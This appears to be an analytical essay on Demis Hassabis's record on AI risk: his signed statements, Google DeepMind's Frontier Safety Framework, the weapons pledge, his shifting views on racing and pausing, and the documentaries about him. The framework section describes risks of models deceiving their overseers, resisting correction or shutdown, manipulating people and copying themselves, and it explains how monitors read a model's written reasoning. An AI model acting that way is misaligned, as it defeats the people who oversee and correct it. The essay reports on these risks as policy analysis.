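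### Is speech milder than signature?

Before 2023, the statements Hassabis signed were stronger on risk than what he said in interviews. He endorsed principles on existential risk and promised never to support lethal autonomous weapons, while his interviews were mostly about games, the brain and scientific discovery. Since 2023, his spoken warnings have been the stronger ones. He has signed none of these statements since the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, but he now says aloud that major AI incidents may be a year away.

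Hassabis almost certainly did not sign the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In its newsletter that month, the Future of Life Institute highlighted eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and a few executives of smaller AI companies. It would very likely have mentioned Hassabis if he had signed, since he was a Nobel laureate and ran Google's AI lab.

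"Pacing the Frontier" is the more interesting omission. Its signatories, all employees of AI companies, wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. On the day it appeared it had 1,134 signatories, including 191 from Google and 267 who signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan names Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, among the signatories, and Notebookcheck names Legg. Neither names Hassabis as a signatory, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed.

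His absence may mean only that he preferred his own text. That same month he had published his essay asking for an American standards body. According to thezvi, he modelled the body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that much of the industry praised the idea. In his own proposal, he could include the paragraph on benefits that he felt was missing in 2023. But nobody else is bound by the proposal, and he can revise it whenever he likes.

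In interviews, Hassabis doesn't contradict the extinction sentence he signed. Whenever an interviewer raises the subject, he repeats that extinction is a real risk and that it deserves global attention. Comparing these claims is fairer than comparing tone, because much of the difference in tone comes from length. In a two-hour podcast he has time to talk about cures, clean energy and space travel, which the signed sentence has no room for, so a reader who counts hopeful and worried remarks will conclude that he is calmer in conversation than in print.

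What each text required of DeepMind explains his choices better than its tone does. The statements he signed in 2015, 2017 and 2023 called for research, cooperation or attention from governments, and none required DeepMind to give up anything it was doing. He refused the two that would have stopped its main work. "Pacing the Frontier" fits this pattern badly, since it would have required nothing of Google at the time. The pattern also doesn't prove he was insincere, because he may have refused a pause on the grounds that he thought it would fail. The pledge on weapons is the only text he signed that restricted his own lab, so it deserves the closest look.

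On 1 December 2026 Hassabis reposted a message from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the governance of AI, calling it "very important", according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Endorsing someone on social media falls somewhere between signing a statement and speaking, but this post is an even smaller commitment than a signature and doesn't tie him to any particular policy.

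### The safety framework he promised

In February 2024, Hassabis made a promise that outsiders can check, saying DeepMind would publish technical papers on its safety rules within the next few months. Patel had asked whether the lab would publish a framework like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, under which a lab stops developing or releasing a model if it reaches certain abilities before the right safeguards are ready. Hassabis replied "Watch this space" and said DeepMind already had such rules implicitly, through internal safety councils that Legg and others chaired.

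Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, less than three months later. It defines "critical capability levels", abilities at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added protection. A model reaches one of the biology levels, for example, if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Another level covers models that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. The lab tests models for signs that they are approaching a level, and aimed to do so each time effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. Hassabis thought a lab should increase computing power by about tenfold at most between generations, so this schedule would normally include at least one test before a new model reached full scale.

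Patel had asked about a commitment to stop, but the framework made stopping one option among several. If a model came too close to a level before protections were ready, Google would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

The lab has since revised its Frontier Safety Framework. The second version, from 4 February 2025, added a danger Hassabis had described to Patel a year earlier, that a system might deliberately deceive the people in charge of it. Google's answer was to have automated monitors read the model's written reasoning, which works only while models do their important thinking in writing that people can follow. In the same version, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation, meaning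 models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and covered models that might resist correction or shutdown. It also extended safety reviews to some systems that Google used only internally.

So Hassabis kept his promise on time, and the framework grew to cover both of his classes of risk. The condition about other developers weakens it, though, because a lab that waits for its competitors before protecting its models is reasoning as labs in a race do. Hassabis might answer that one careful lab can't protect the public from a careless one. That is true, but his remark to Patel about a lying system made no exception for what competitors were doing.

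Google did worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. The report gave little detail and did not name the outside organisations that had tested the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had signed commitments to be open about how it applied its safety rules and to explain how outsiders, if any, took part in assessing risks.

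PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to Hassabis, accuses Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" those commitments. About 60 British parliamentarians backed the letter that August, including the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti and the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

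The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing, so Google could claim to have complied, and a company that labels a release "experimental" can say that the full report comes with the finished product. This defence is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's own argument against experimenting on the public, because the public was already using the model. The framework had worked as intended inside the company, but because of the delay, outsiders learned from Google's report only after release that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning threshold for one of the framework's cyberattack levels, though not the level itself.

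### The weapons pledge

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists Google DeepMind first among the organisations and Hassabis first among the individuals, followed by Legg and Suleyman. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. They argued that it is wrong for a machine to take a life when nobody is answerable for the decision, and that such weapons could start an arms race that governments would struggle to control.

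The pledge covers weapons that identify, target and kill a person without anyone making the final decision, as Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. It leaves out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. It would allow a program that studied aerial video and recommended targets to an officer, who then approved each strike.

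Google's AI principles, published a month before the pledge, were broader. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, which would include many systems that keep a person in charge. Google removed that passage on 4 February 2025, the day the second version of the safety framework came out. Hassabis announced the change with James Manyika, a senior vice-president who had also signed the extinction sentence. Their post described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and called for companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google replaced the ban with a promise of human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law.

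Here Hassabis publicly reversed a position he had benefited from. According to thezvi, he had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like its later military work would happen. The reason he and Manyika gave for the change is not absurd, since war had returned to Europe after 2018 and other countries' armies were adopting AI. But by 2025 he was using competition between governments as a reason to take part, although they were already competing over AI in 2018 and the signatories of that year's pledge treated the prospect of an arms race as a reason to refuse.

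Google's change did not cancel the separate pledge, and both names remain on the Institute's list. The conflict came in April 2026, when an agreement allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful purpose. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a lawful purpose could include the weapons that Hassabis and DeepMind promised not to support. thezvi reads the terms that way and reports that Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned after failing to prevent them.

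The signatories promised not to support the use of such weapons, as well as not to build them. Google could argue that selling a general model to a government is not the same as supporting one particular use of it, but the promise makes that argument weaker, and a supplier that wanted to keep it could have written an exclusion into the contract. The work takes place on classified networks, so outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the Pentagon ever uses Gemini for such weapons.

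## What did he say about racing before and after ChatGPT?

In 2025 Hassabis cited competition between governments as a reason for Google to accept military work that its principles had ruled out. He had publicly worried about competition for years, but mostly about laboratories racing to build AGI first. His earliest substantial remarks on the subject date from January 2017, when DeepMind had no chatbot product and few serious rivals.

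### Asilomar, 2017

Hassabis warned about racing at the California conference that produced the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute's programme lists him on a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", with Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and five others. Guerreschi's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* transcribes parts of the discussion. When someone asked which problem people should work on first, Hassabis chose coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which labs cut corners, which he said could happen because safety work doesn't make a system more capable and may even hold it back a bit. He expected coordination to be hardest between governments. He also thought people had given too little thought to how many AGIs there should be and who would set their goals.

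He proposed that the most capable developers agree on safety procedures, or agree to verify their systems first even if that took three years. He later estimated that a new version of Gemini takes about six months, so a lab that kept such an agreement for three years would miss about six versions.

Guerreschi favours international oversight and chose his passages to suit that view. He typed them carelessly and inserted the words "AI leaders" in the remark about three years, so it isn't certain whom Hassabis wanted to agree. But the substance of the remark fits the principle on racing from the same conference, that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting" (Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*).

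Bostrom was less hopeful. He told the panel that it was hard to see anyone going slowly when the first to reach superintelligence would gain so much, and that the best chance was for the leader to be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months. This is an awkward solution for anyone who dislikes racing, because labs get a lead by racing. Hassabis's proposal didn't depend on one lab leading, but rivals would have to trust or check one another. Musk wanted a government regulator like those for aircraft, cars and drugs, and what Hassabis proposed in 2026 was closer to that than to his own earlier idea.

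### "In the vanguard"

In early 2022, on DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis told the mathematician Hannah Fry that he had always imagined a pause as AGI came close. During it, labs would stop improving performance, analyse their systems in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what the systems could and couldn't do. He wanted the world's best mathematicians to set aside their own problems to help, and said he had already raised this with Terence Tao. He did not say what he would do about rivals who carried on.

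In his first conversation with Fridman, that summer, Hassabis explained why he was in the race. He thought AI was "too big an idea" for any one organisation to run and should belong to humanity, but he expected some group of pioneers to get there first. "I hope we're in the vanguard so we can influence how that goes", he said. He thought it mattered who the pioneers were, because even a system that learned most things for itself would keep some of its makers' culture and values.

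He was pessimistic about global cooperation, and pointed to climate change as a case where countries had failed to work together. He hoped AI would eventually produce such abundance that people had less to compete for, though he conceded that some would still want power over others. But that abundance would come after AGI, so it can't ease the race to build it.

Fridman also asked whether so much power might corrupt him. Hassabis said he thought about this all the time. His defences were all personal: family, old Cambridge friends, ethical colleagues, and the humbling experience of learning new subjects. Just over a year earlier, Alphabet had ended DeepMind's attempt to win a formal check on its owner.

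In that interview, he said that language models were not ready to deploy in products at scale, at least for the time being. Researchers did not understand them well enough, he said, and lacked the tools to analyse them and the guardrails to control them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later.

### After ChatGPT

In January 2023, Hassabis still favored caution. He told TIME that this was the right approach and that DeepMind might offer its own chatbot, Sparrow, to a limited group of testers later that year. But he was already thinking about rivals differently, and complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other labs' research without contributing any. DeepMind merged with Google Brain three months later, and Gemini reached the public in December.

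Researchers still lacked the understanding he had asked for in 2022. In February 2024 he told Patel that analysis techniques weren't sophisticated enough to locate where in a network a skill had improved. Asked what he would need to see before developing a system that might rapidly improve itself, he said researchers would have to understand far more "than we do today" before he could even list the conditions. Google had therefore deployed a language model at scale without meeting the condition he had set eighteen months earlier. His defence, that current systems weren't dangerous, is reasonable, and nothing terrible followed. But in 2022 he had wanted researchers to understand the systems before release, which is a harder test than nobody expecting them to do serious harm.

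He also explained in these years why he had not signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. He argued that the whole world, including China, would have to stop, but only the signatories would have done so, and nobody could have monitored the pause. He thought a longer moratorium might make things worse. If labs stopped training for ten years while chipmakers carried on, a talented teenager might have the power of a data centre at home when the ban ended, and the race would include thousands of strangers instead of a few labs whose leaders all know each other.

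The argument about chips is a good one against a moratorium that covers only training, but not against one that also covers chips. It is weak against a short pause, because computers don't improve that much in six months. It also seems inconsistent with the pause he had described to Fry, since chipmakers would have kept working during that one too. Perhaps he would answer that AGI was close in that scenario and that every leading lab would be taking part. That would make the two positions compatible, but only through conditions he added in 2023 and had not attached in 2022.

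In his conversation with Patel, he complained that so much venture capital was pouring in that everyone was "almost losing their minds", and he hoped that a careful, scientific approach wouldn't get lost. But he thought ChatGPT had some benefits for coordination. He said that chatbots had alerted governments, academics and civil society to what was coming, which had created opportunities, and he called the British safety summit of November 2023 a big success. Ideally, he wanted a discussion at the level of the United Nations.

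Hassabis said that without ChatGPT, DeepMind would have kept to specialised systems for longer. He described those systems as "built off of the main track". That track was AGI, and in this account DeepMind would have stayed on it, so he was not saying that it would have moved towards AGI more slowly. The public would have seen less of the work and had less say in it. As he told it, ChatGPT changed when people noticed and how many companies joined in. That is a smaller regret than his wish, at Stanford in 2026, for a slower effort along the lines of CERN.

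### CERN instead of the Manhattan Project

By 2025 the competition was also between countries. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports a February 2025 interview in which he warned about "powerful agentic systems" but said they "are going to be built" because they would be more useful, economically and scientifically.

When Fridman asked him in July 2025 about winning the race to AGI, Hassabis said this was the wrong way to look at something so consequential. He thought the leading labs had a joint responsibility to bring the technology safely into the world, and he preferred CERN as a model to the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, had an enemy to beat and kept its results secret even from the Soviet Union, then an ally. CERN was founded by countries that had recently been at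 war, and its members share the cost of its machines and publish what they find.

CERN has never faced the kind of competition that Hassabis wants a similar institute for AGI to solve, though. Nobody can make a fortune by being first to detect a particle, and no government feels threatened when a rival's physicists help. CERN also has few competitors because its largest accelerator is too expensive for most countries to duplicate. Several companies can already afford to pursue AGI, and they have raised their money by promising investors the profits. Hassabis hasn't explained why they would hand their best models to a shared institute. His pride in "relentless shipping", in the same conversation, also fits poorly with his view that winning is the wrong way to look at AGI.

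### "Better for the world"

Hassabis spoke with Dario Amodei at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast implied, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would need coordination. He said minimum international safety standards for deployment were vitally needed. He was confident that scientists could solve the technical risks given enough time and collaboration, and said the danger came from fragmented projects racing each other. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, suggested that everyone should hope AGI took longer, he said "I would prefer that" and "I think that would be better for the world", and she pointed out that he and Amodei could do something about it.

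Amodei had already given their shared excuse. He said that he too would have preferred Hassabis's later date, but that he couldn't slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

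Hassabis has never made his position depend so heavily on chips. But in the same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would stop too, and he said he thought so. He added that a pause by only one company, or even only the West, would be no use. He gave the same answer about the letter in 2023. It is a very safe answer, since nobody can know that every company and country has stopped.

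Earlier in the Davos session, he had described bringing back "the intensity and focus" of a start-up to Google's researchers, and said they were "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly" into products. Within about half an hour, then, he said both that he was speeding up and that he wished everyone would slow down. These statements are consistent if a lab can only slow down together with the others, but they imply that his stated preference had no effect on what his lab was doing.

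### The slowdown clause

Hassabis first proposed a mechanism in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". He called the present situation an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress was outrunning understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. He also said that competition brought the benefits sooner.

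Labs would at first voluntarily submit their models to his proposed American standards body up to 30 days before release. The scheme would later become mandatory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. The passage most relevant to racing, quoted by thezvi, says the body could increase its demands if the situation was serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) led with this power. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described it as potentially a mandated pause, which is stronger than "coordinating a slowdown".

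A government-backed body could openly arrange for four competing companies to delay their products. If the heads of those companies agreed to do so in private, they would risk breaking competition law, however good their motives. With an official body coordinating the delay, no company would have to delay first.

Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, doubted that this body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown, and said the essay didn't make clear what was voluntary. Eli Tyre, another critic thezvi quotes, asked whether a lab could escape review by never releasing its model and using it only inside the company to develop better ones. Tyre's objection is more damaging, because labs race to develop models internally, and a check before release can delay a product for a month without delaying the next model. The blogger Peter Wildeford compared FINRA with the government regulator that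 oversees it, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and argued that AI would need a counterpart to each.

Hassabis rejected a pause in 2023 because it would not bind China, an objection that also applies to an American standards body. He could say that he meant the body as the start of something international, or that the leading American labs could delay briefly and stay ahead, as Bostrom argued in 2017. But either answer could also have been used to defend the pause letter, which called for governments to step in if the labs refused.

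In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on how fast to move, and global cooperation. Hassabis endorsed the call, having already asked for two of the three at Asilomar nearly ten years earlier. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

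Hassabis could not have made such a promise for Google, because he had handed the daily running of the lab to Kavukcuoglu five weeks earlier. The text that Google's chief executive signed at the White House that month was voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it dealt with internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which are ways of supervising a lab rather than slowing it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the next day, 18 days after Amodei's essay. Google limited who could use the model at first, but a staged release only controls how soon the public gets a model, and the lab can train its successor in the meantime.

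### The case for staying at the frontier

Hassabis has never set out his justification for staying at the frontier in one place, but its parts are consistent. He thinks someone is going to build AGI, and that it matters who does because the builders' values will shape the result. He also thinks the people at the frontier have the most influence over how it happens, so a lab that cares about safety should stay there, even while it wishes everyone would go more slowly.

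Someone will probably build AGI in the long run, but Hassabis's argument also requires that others would build it about as soon without him. He told Patel that in 2010 "no one was thinking about AI let alone AGI", which is a mild exaggeration. The competitors who now make it dangerous to stop did not yet exist, so when he founded DeepMind his argument rested on a forecast about other people. He has also said that a single product launch brought general assistants forward by years. If one company's decision could do that, companies have some control over the timing.

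DeepMind also helped to create its competitors. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later made public by Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google's AI effort was DeepMind, so Altman was using Hassabis's own argument, with Hassabis as the careless developer. OpenAI opened that December. Several of its senior staff later left, partly because they disagreed about safety, and founded Anthropic. Each lab could honestly say that it joined the race to make it safer, but each also added another competitor.

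The argument depends on how much a careful lab's arrival speeds up the race. The real risks are unknown, but suppose a careless lab that builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a one in four chance of being first, the risk falls to 17.5%. But its arrival also makes everyone hurry, and if that raises all the risks by more than a seventh, the world would have been safer without it. A fairly small effect on the speed of the race can therefore cancel a careful lab's advantage, and Hassabis has not tried to estimate that effect. He came close to admitting that it exists when he told Axios in 2025 that Google had published the transformer, AlphaGo and most of what the industry is built on, and added: "Clearly that makes progress go faster."

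Hassabis's claim that it matters who builds AGI has good support, though not all of it helps Google. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the Pentagon contract, contrasted Google with its competitor Anthropic, which had defended its limits on military use under pressure from the Pentagon. The two companies behaved differently, so the builder's values evidently have some effect.

The Pentagon contract is also the best test of whether being at the frontier gives Hassabis influence. According to thezvi, Turner sent him a direct message as a last attempt to stop it. Hassabis referred Turner to two senior policy staff, who did not act on the proposal until Google had signed. More than 250 DeepMind employees had signed a petition on the subject. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, quotes Hassabis as saying that safety isn't about governance structures, and that he had decided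 to put the energy of the old negotiations over independence "into creating real trust" instead. Either Google's leaders overruled him, in which case trust gave him less power than a binding agreement would have, or he agreed with the decision, in which case the values at the frontier were not the ones he had signed up to in 2018. He has said that nothing about DeepMind's principles has changed.

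He has had more success in influencing the public debate. Altman called the July essay "thoughtful", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also praised it. Gemini was behind its rivals and missing release dates at the time, which suggests that people listen to Hassabis as much for his record and his Nobel Prize as for his latest model. He may need to be near the frontier to be heard, but he does not seem to need to lead it, which weakens the case for shipping "more and more quickly".

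Hassabis answers the complaint that he is feeding the race by pointing to his relationships. He told Fridman that he was on good terms with nearly all the heads of the leading labs, and that these relationships would matter when things became more serious because the labs could use them to cooperate on safety. The argument has some merit, since people who haven't spoken for years are unlikely to agree on a slowdown in a crisis, and a lab that had dropped out would have nothing to offer in the talks. It gained some support in September 2026, when three rival leaders publicly agreed within days that the pace was a problem.

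But channels are a means of making an agreement, and more than a decade of them had produced no agreement to slow down. They also belong to people rather than companies, so when Hassabis changed jobs in August, his friendships were no longer channels to the person who decides what Google trains next.

### What moved

| When | What he would slow or stop | What he said it would take |
|---|---|---|
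| Jan 2017, Asilomar | Finished systems, perhaps for three years, while labs verified them | Agreement among the most capable developers |
| Early 2022, DeepMind's podcast | Improvements in performance as AGI came close | No condition about rivals |
| Mar 2023, the pause letter | Nothing; he refused a six-month halt | The whole world, including China, and someone to monitor it |
| Feb 2024, Patel | Training of one model | A system that disobeyed and then lied about it |
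| Jan 2026, Davos and Bloomberg | The overall pace | International coordination; for a full pause, everyone |
| July 2026, his essay | Development at the leading labs | An American standards body that judged it necessary |

Hassabis has consistently wanted AI projects to coordinate. In 2017, before ChatGPT and when the argument brought Google no benefit, he said that competing projects would skimp on safety, and he gave almost the same explanation in 2026. His wish for coordination is among the best-documented parts of his outlook.

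Hassabis's conditions for a pause changed in a way that doesn't reflect well on him. While AGI seemed distant and DeepMind had little to lose, he talked about years of verification and a voluntary halt. From 2023, when people called for a halt that would have applied to him immediately, he said the whole world would have to take part. He relaxed that in July 2026 by accepting a slowdown among the leading labs, but left the decision to an institution that did not exist. The change is partly fair, because a proposal needs more careful terms when someone might adopt it, and because far more companies were in the race by 2023. Still, he has never backed a pause on terms that would have stopped his own lab at the time.

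Hassabis's conduct changed the most. In the summer of 2022 he thought language models needed more research before anyone deployed them widely. Eighteen months later his lab's model was in use around the world, and by 2026 he was proud of how fast the next ones were coming. Commercial pressure explains this better than new evidence about safety, since he was still saying in 2024 that researchers did not understand the systems.

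At Asilomar, Hassabis suggested a three-year check before AGI's release. If AGI arrived between late 2028 and late 2029, as he forecast in October 2026, that check would keep it from the public until late 2031 at the earliest. By contrast, the review he proposed in July 2026 would start at most 30 days before release.

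## What do the documentaries and other authorised accounts add, and what do they leave out?

The documentaries about Hassabis leave out that in 2022 he thought language models weren't ready for wide use, and that he took charge of Google's language models less than a year later. The documentaries, DeepMind's podcast, a conversation in an academic journal and a biography are all authorised accounts, meaning that he or his company helped to make them. Cooperation gives an author access that reporters don't get, but it also gives the subject some influence over what the audience learns.

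### The two films

Both films began with a request from Hassabis. The producer Gary Krieg recalled in an early 2025 interview with Ain't It Cool News, *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, that Hassabis had asked Google Creative Lab, where Krieg was working, to send a camera crew to AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul. Greg Kohs, who had also worked for Creative Lab, became the director. The crew filmed in London in the weeks before the match, and by the second day in Seoul they knew they had a feature film. *AlphaGo* came out in 2017 and ran on Netflix. It is now free on YouTube (Engadget, *You can now watch a Google DeepMind doc for free*), where it has had tens of millions of views.

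Kohs and Krieg kept filming at the lab for *The Thinking Game*, an 84-minute film that follows Hassabis from Atari games to AlphaFold. Kohs said they had "full access to the lab", provided they didn't tell one team what another was doing. Google says they filmed for five years, although Kohs first met Hassabis in 2016 and the opening includes news coverage of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Tribeca's listing dates the first screening to 7 June 2024 in New York. The film screened in Vancouver that October, and Nada Mucho's *VIFF 2024 Review* (2024) called it "the perfect crash course on AI". It went on sale online on 7 February 2025, and Google put it on YouTube for free in November 2025.

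It is less clear who paid for *The Thinking Game* and who approved the final cut. Wikipedia's article on the film lists three production companies (Across the Pond, Reel As Dirt and Cityspeak Films) and names Google DeepMind as distributor. Tribeca's credits also list two executive producers, Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes, but not their employers. Kohs and Krieg didn't discuss money or editorial control with Ain't It Cool News, but Krieg said Hassabis told them early on, "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it."

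The advice probably improved the film, since Kohs said that test audiences could not follow early cuts. But when people explain on camera why they do their work, they mostly give reasons that reflect well on them. Whoever had final say over the edit, the subject's own company had sent the original crew, let the film-makers into the building and distributed the film.

### "I hope it's within my lifetime"

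About 55 minutes into *The Thinking Game*, Hassabis visits the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where someone asks how many big breakthroughs it will take to get to AGI. He estimates "about a dozen" and adds, "I hope it's within my lifetime". The person who then introduces his talk says the Royal Society elected him the previous year, so the scene dates from 2019. Although the film came out five years later, the footage shows what he said at the time rather than a later recollection.

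The figure matches the top of the range he gave in September 2018, which suggests that he was quoted correctly then. The remark about his lifetime matters more, because his printed interviews of the 2010s contain no comparable forecast of when AGI would arrive. He was in his early forties, and a British man of that age can expect to live about 40 more years, so AGI could arrive as late as about 2060 and still fulfil his hope.

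That includes 2030, the end of the 20-year plan, but a 42-year-old rarely says he hopes something will happen before he dies if he expects it in 11 years. A dozen breakthroughs by 2030 would also have meant more than one a year.

The exchange was casual and ended with a remark that all scientists hope so, and DeepMind was then wary of alarming the public about AGI, so he may have been playing down his expectations. Still, the scene makes it less likely that 2030 was his best guess in 2019, whatever the founders had planned.

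Other speakers in the film describe how expectations at the lab changed. One says that the technology is coming "a lot sooner" than even "we" thought 18 to 24 months earlier. That line comes shortly after a protester shouts "Pause AI!", which probably places it in 2023. Another describes how a person's thinking changes on realising that AGI could arrive "on my watch" instead of one day in the future. Since 2024 Hassabis has told interviewers that the project is on track. These accounts could all be true if the lab had fallen behind its plan by 2021 and then caught up, but then its outlook would have been less steady than "on track" implies.

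The film includes an early company talk that gives DeepMind's mission as building "the world's first general learning machine". Like Hassabis's interviews of the 2010s, the talk describes a kind of system but doesn't specify how capable it must be. A later speaker does, saying that full AGI "will be able to do any cognitive task a person can do", which is close to Hassabis's current definition.

Hassabis's comments on safety in the film are close to what he told Patel in 2024. He says AI developers should not "move fast and break things", and that scientists should first study powerful technologies in controlled conditions. He also criticises Robert Oppenheimer and other leaders of the Manhattan Project for getting caught up in the excitement and thinking about the morals too late. Yet earlier in the film, a speaker proudly recalls how "we collected this Manhattan Project, if you like", to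 solve AI. DeepMind's people were evidently comfortable with the comparison before Hassabis started to recommend CERN as a model instead.

### The sale, the military and the products

Before the sale to Google, a friend of Hassabis wondered whether any commercial owner would give the research time and not be "breathing down their necks". The film follows this within a minute or so with Hassabis saying that DeepMind could "run independently in London", do pure research and "not deal with products". He adds that the investors didn't want to sell and that DeepMind could have got much more money by waiting, but there was "no time to waste".

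The film also gives a reason for the sale missing from the 2018 Times profile. DeepMind was short of computing power, and Hassabis realised that more of it "would accelerate our time scale to AGI massively". If the founders had already settled on 2030 before they had a rich buyer, this should have brought the date forward, but in his account the date stayed the same.

The film does not return to the friend's question about a commercial owner, although the answer changed. Alphabet ended the talks about greater independence in April 2021, months before the release of AlphaFold's predictions, which the film covers. The merger with Google Brain and the start of work on Gemini came before the safety summit in the opening scenes, so Kohs had time to include them. According to Video Highlight's summary, *The Thinking Game*, the closing minutes are about AlphaFold's release and the future of AGI.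 The film shows an AI assistant called Alpha, which describes pictures and answers questions about them, but does not connect it to anything Google sells.

Reviewers noticed the film's limits. Solis's *Parents' Guide to The Thinking Game* called it a "Corporate AI docu with big science ideas and teamwork." Film Review Daily's review, *The Thinking Game*, praised Kohs's work but said that he raised the alarming question of how people might abuse AI and did not debate it, because he had set out to look back at the research. Kohs told the company's story up to 2014, when Google looked like the ideal owner, and then dropped it, so the film's focus on research doesn't fully explain why it left out boardroom disputes.

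Ain't It Cool News did not ask Kohs and Krieg about such criticisms, but Krieg said that the people doing the work matter as much to a storyteller as the work itself. This explains why the film has so little technical detail, but not why it leaves out the merger, which changed those people's jobs.

Military use does come up. As DeepMind prepares its program AlphaStar to play StarCraft, a war game, a speaker warns colleagues that the public may see a "militaristic side" that gamers overlook. In another scene, an interviewer tells Hassabis that he got Google to promise not to let the military use DeepMind's technology for surveillance. He confirms it and says that autonomous weapons are "just a very bad idea". The evidence for most of the sale's terms comes from anonymous sources, so it is valuable to have Hassabis confirm this one himself.

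Google withdrew its public promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, three days before the film went on sale. Home viewers therefore saw Hassabis confirm a promise whose public version Google had just withdrawn.

### Three tellings of the founding

Several people have told the story of DeepMind's founding, so it is a good test of how cooperation affects an account. DeepMind hosts a copy of Whipple's 2018 profile and recommends it in the notes to an interview with Hassabis on its podcast, which Hannah Fry presents. The profile has therefore become something like the company's preferred version. Hodson wrote his account without interviewing Hassabis.

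| Part of the story | *The Thinking Game* | Whipple | Hodson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Hassabis and Legg | Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg | Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg |
| Elixir, his games studio | Left out | He "had learnt enough" and closed it | Lukewarm reviews and flops, then closure in April 2005 |
| First money | Ordinary investors refuse; Peter Thiel accepts | Left out | A year spent seeking one minute with Thiel |
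| Reason for the sale | Computing power and time | Freedom from earnings calls | Cash and computing power, with a contract to keep control |
| A 20-year deadline | None | None | None |

Accounts of Elixir's closure show how a failure can be retold as a step in a plan. Hodson reports that the studio's most ambitious game, Republic: The Revolution, came out in a reduced form and that others flopped. In Whipple's version, Hassabis had simply learnt what he needed about running a company. One of Hodson's own sources, Charles Matthews, who ran a student tournament in the board game Go at Cambridge, partly supports Whipple's version. He thinks Hassabis founded Elixir only to gain experience as a manager. Both versions could be true, since Hassabis could have started the company to learn and still been disappointed when its games didn't sell.

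Matthews also told Hodson that Hassabis at 20 believed certain things had to be in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. "He had a plan", Matthews said. In the film, someone who knew Hassabis in his games years remembers him saying "I want to be the person that solves AI", and another speaker recalls him saying much the same when he took up neuroscience. These recollections are better evidence for an early plan than Hassabis's own word, but the witnesses were speaking decades later about a man who had become famous, and the film-makers chose whom to include.

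These witnesses all attest to the ambition to solve intelligence, but none of them mentions a date. In the film's account of the founding, the founders said in their pitch that AGI "may not even be possible" and that they weren't sure how to build it. Apart from what Legg wrote, the evidence for a 20-year deadline comes from what Hassabis has said since ChatGPT's release.

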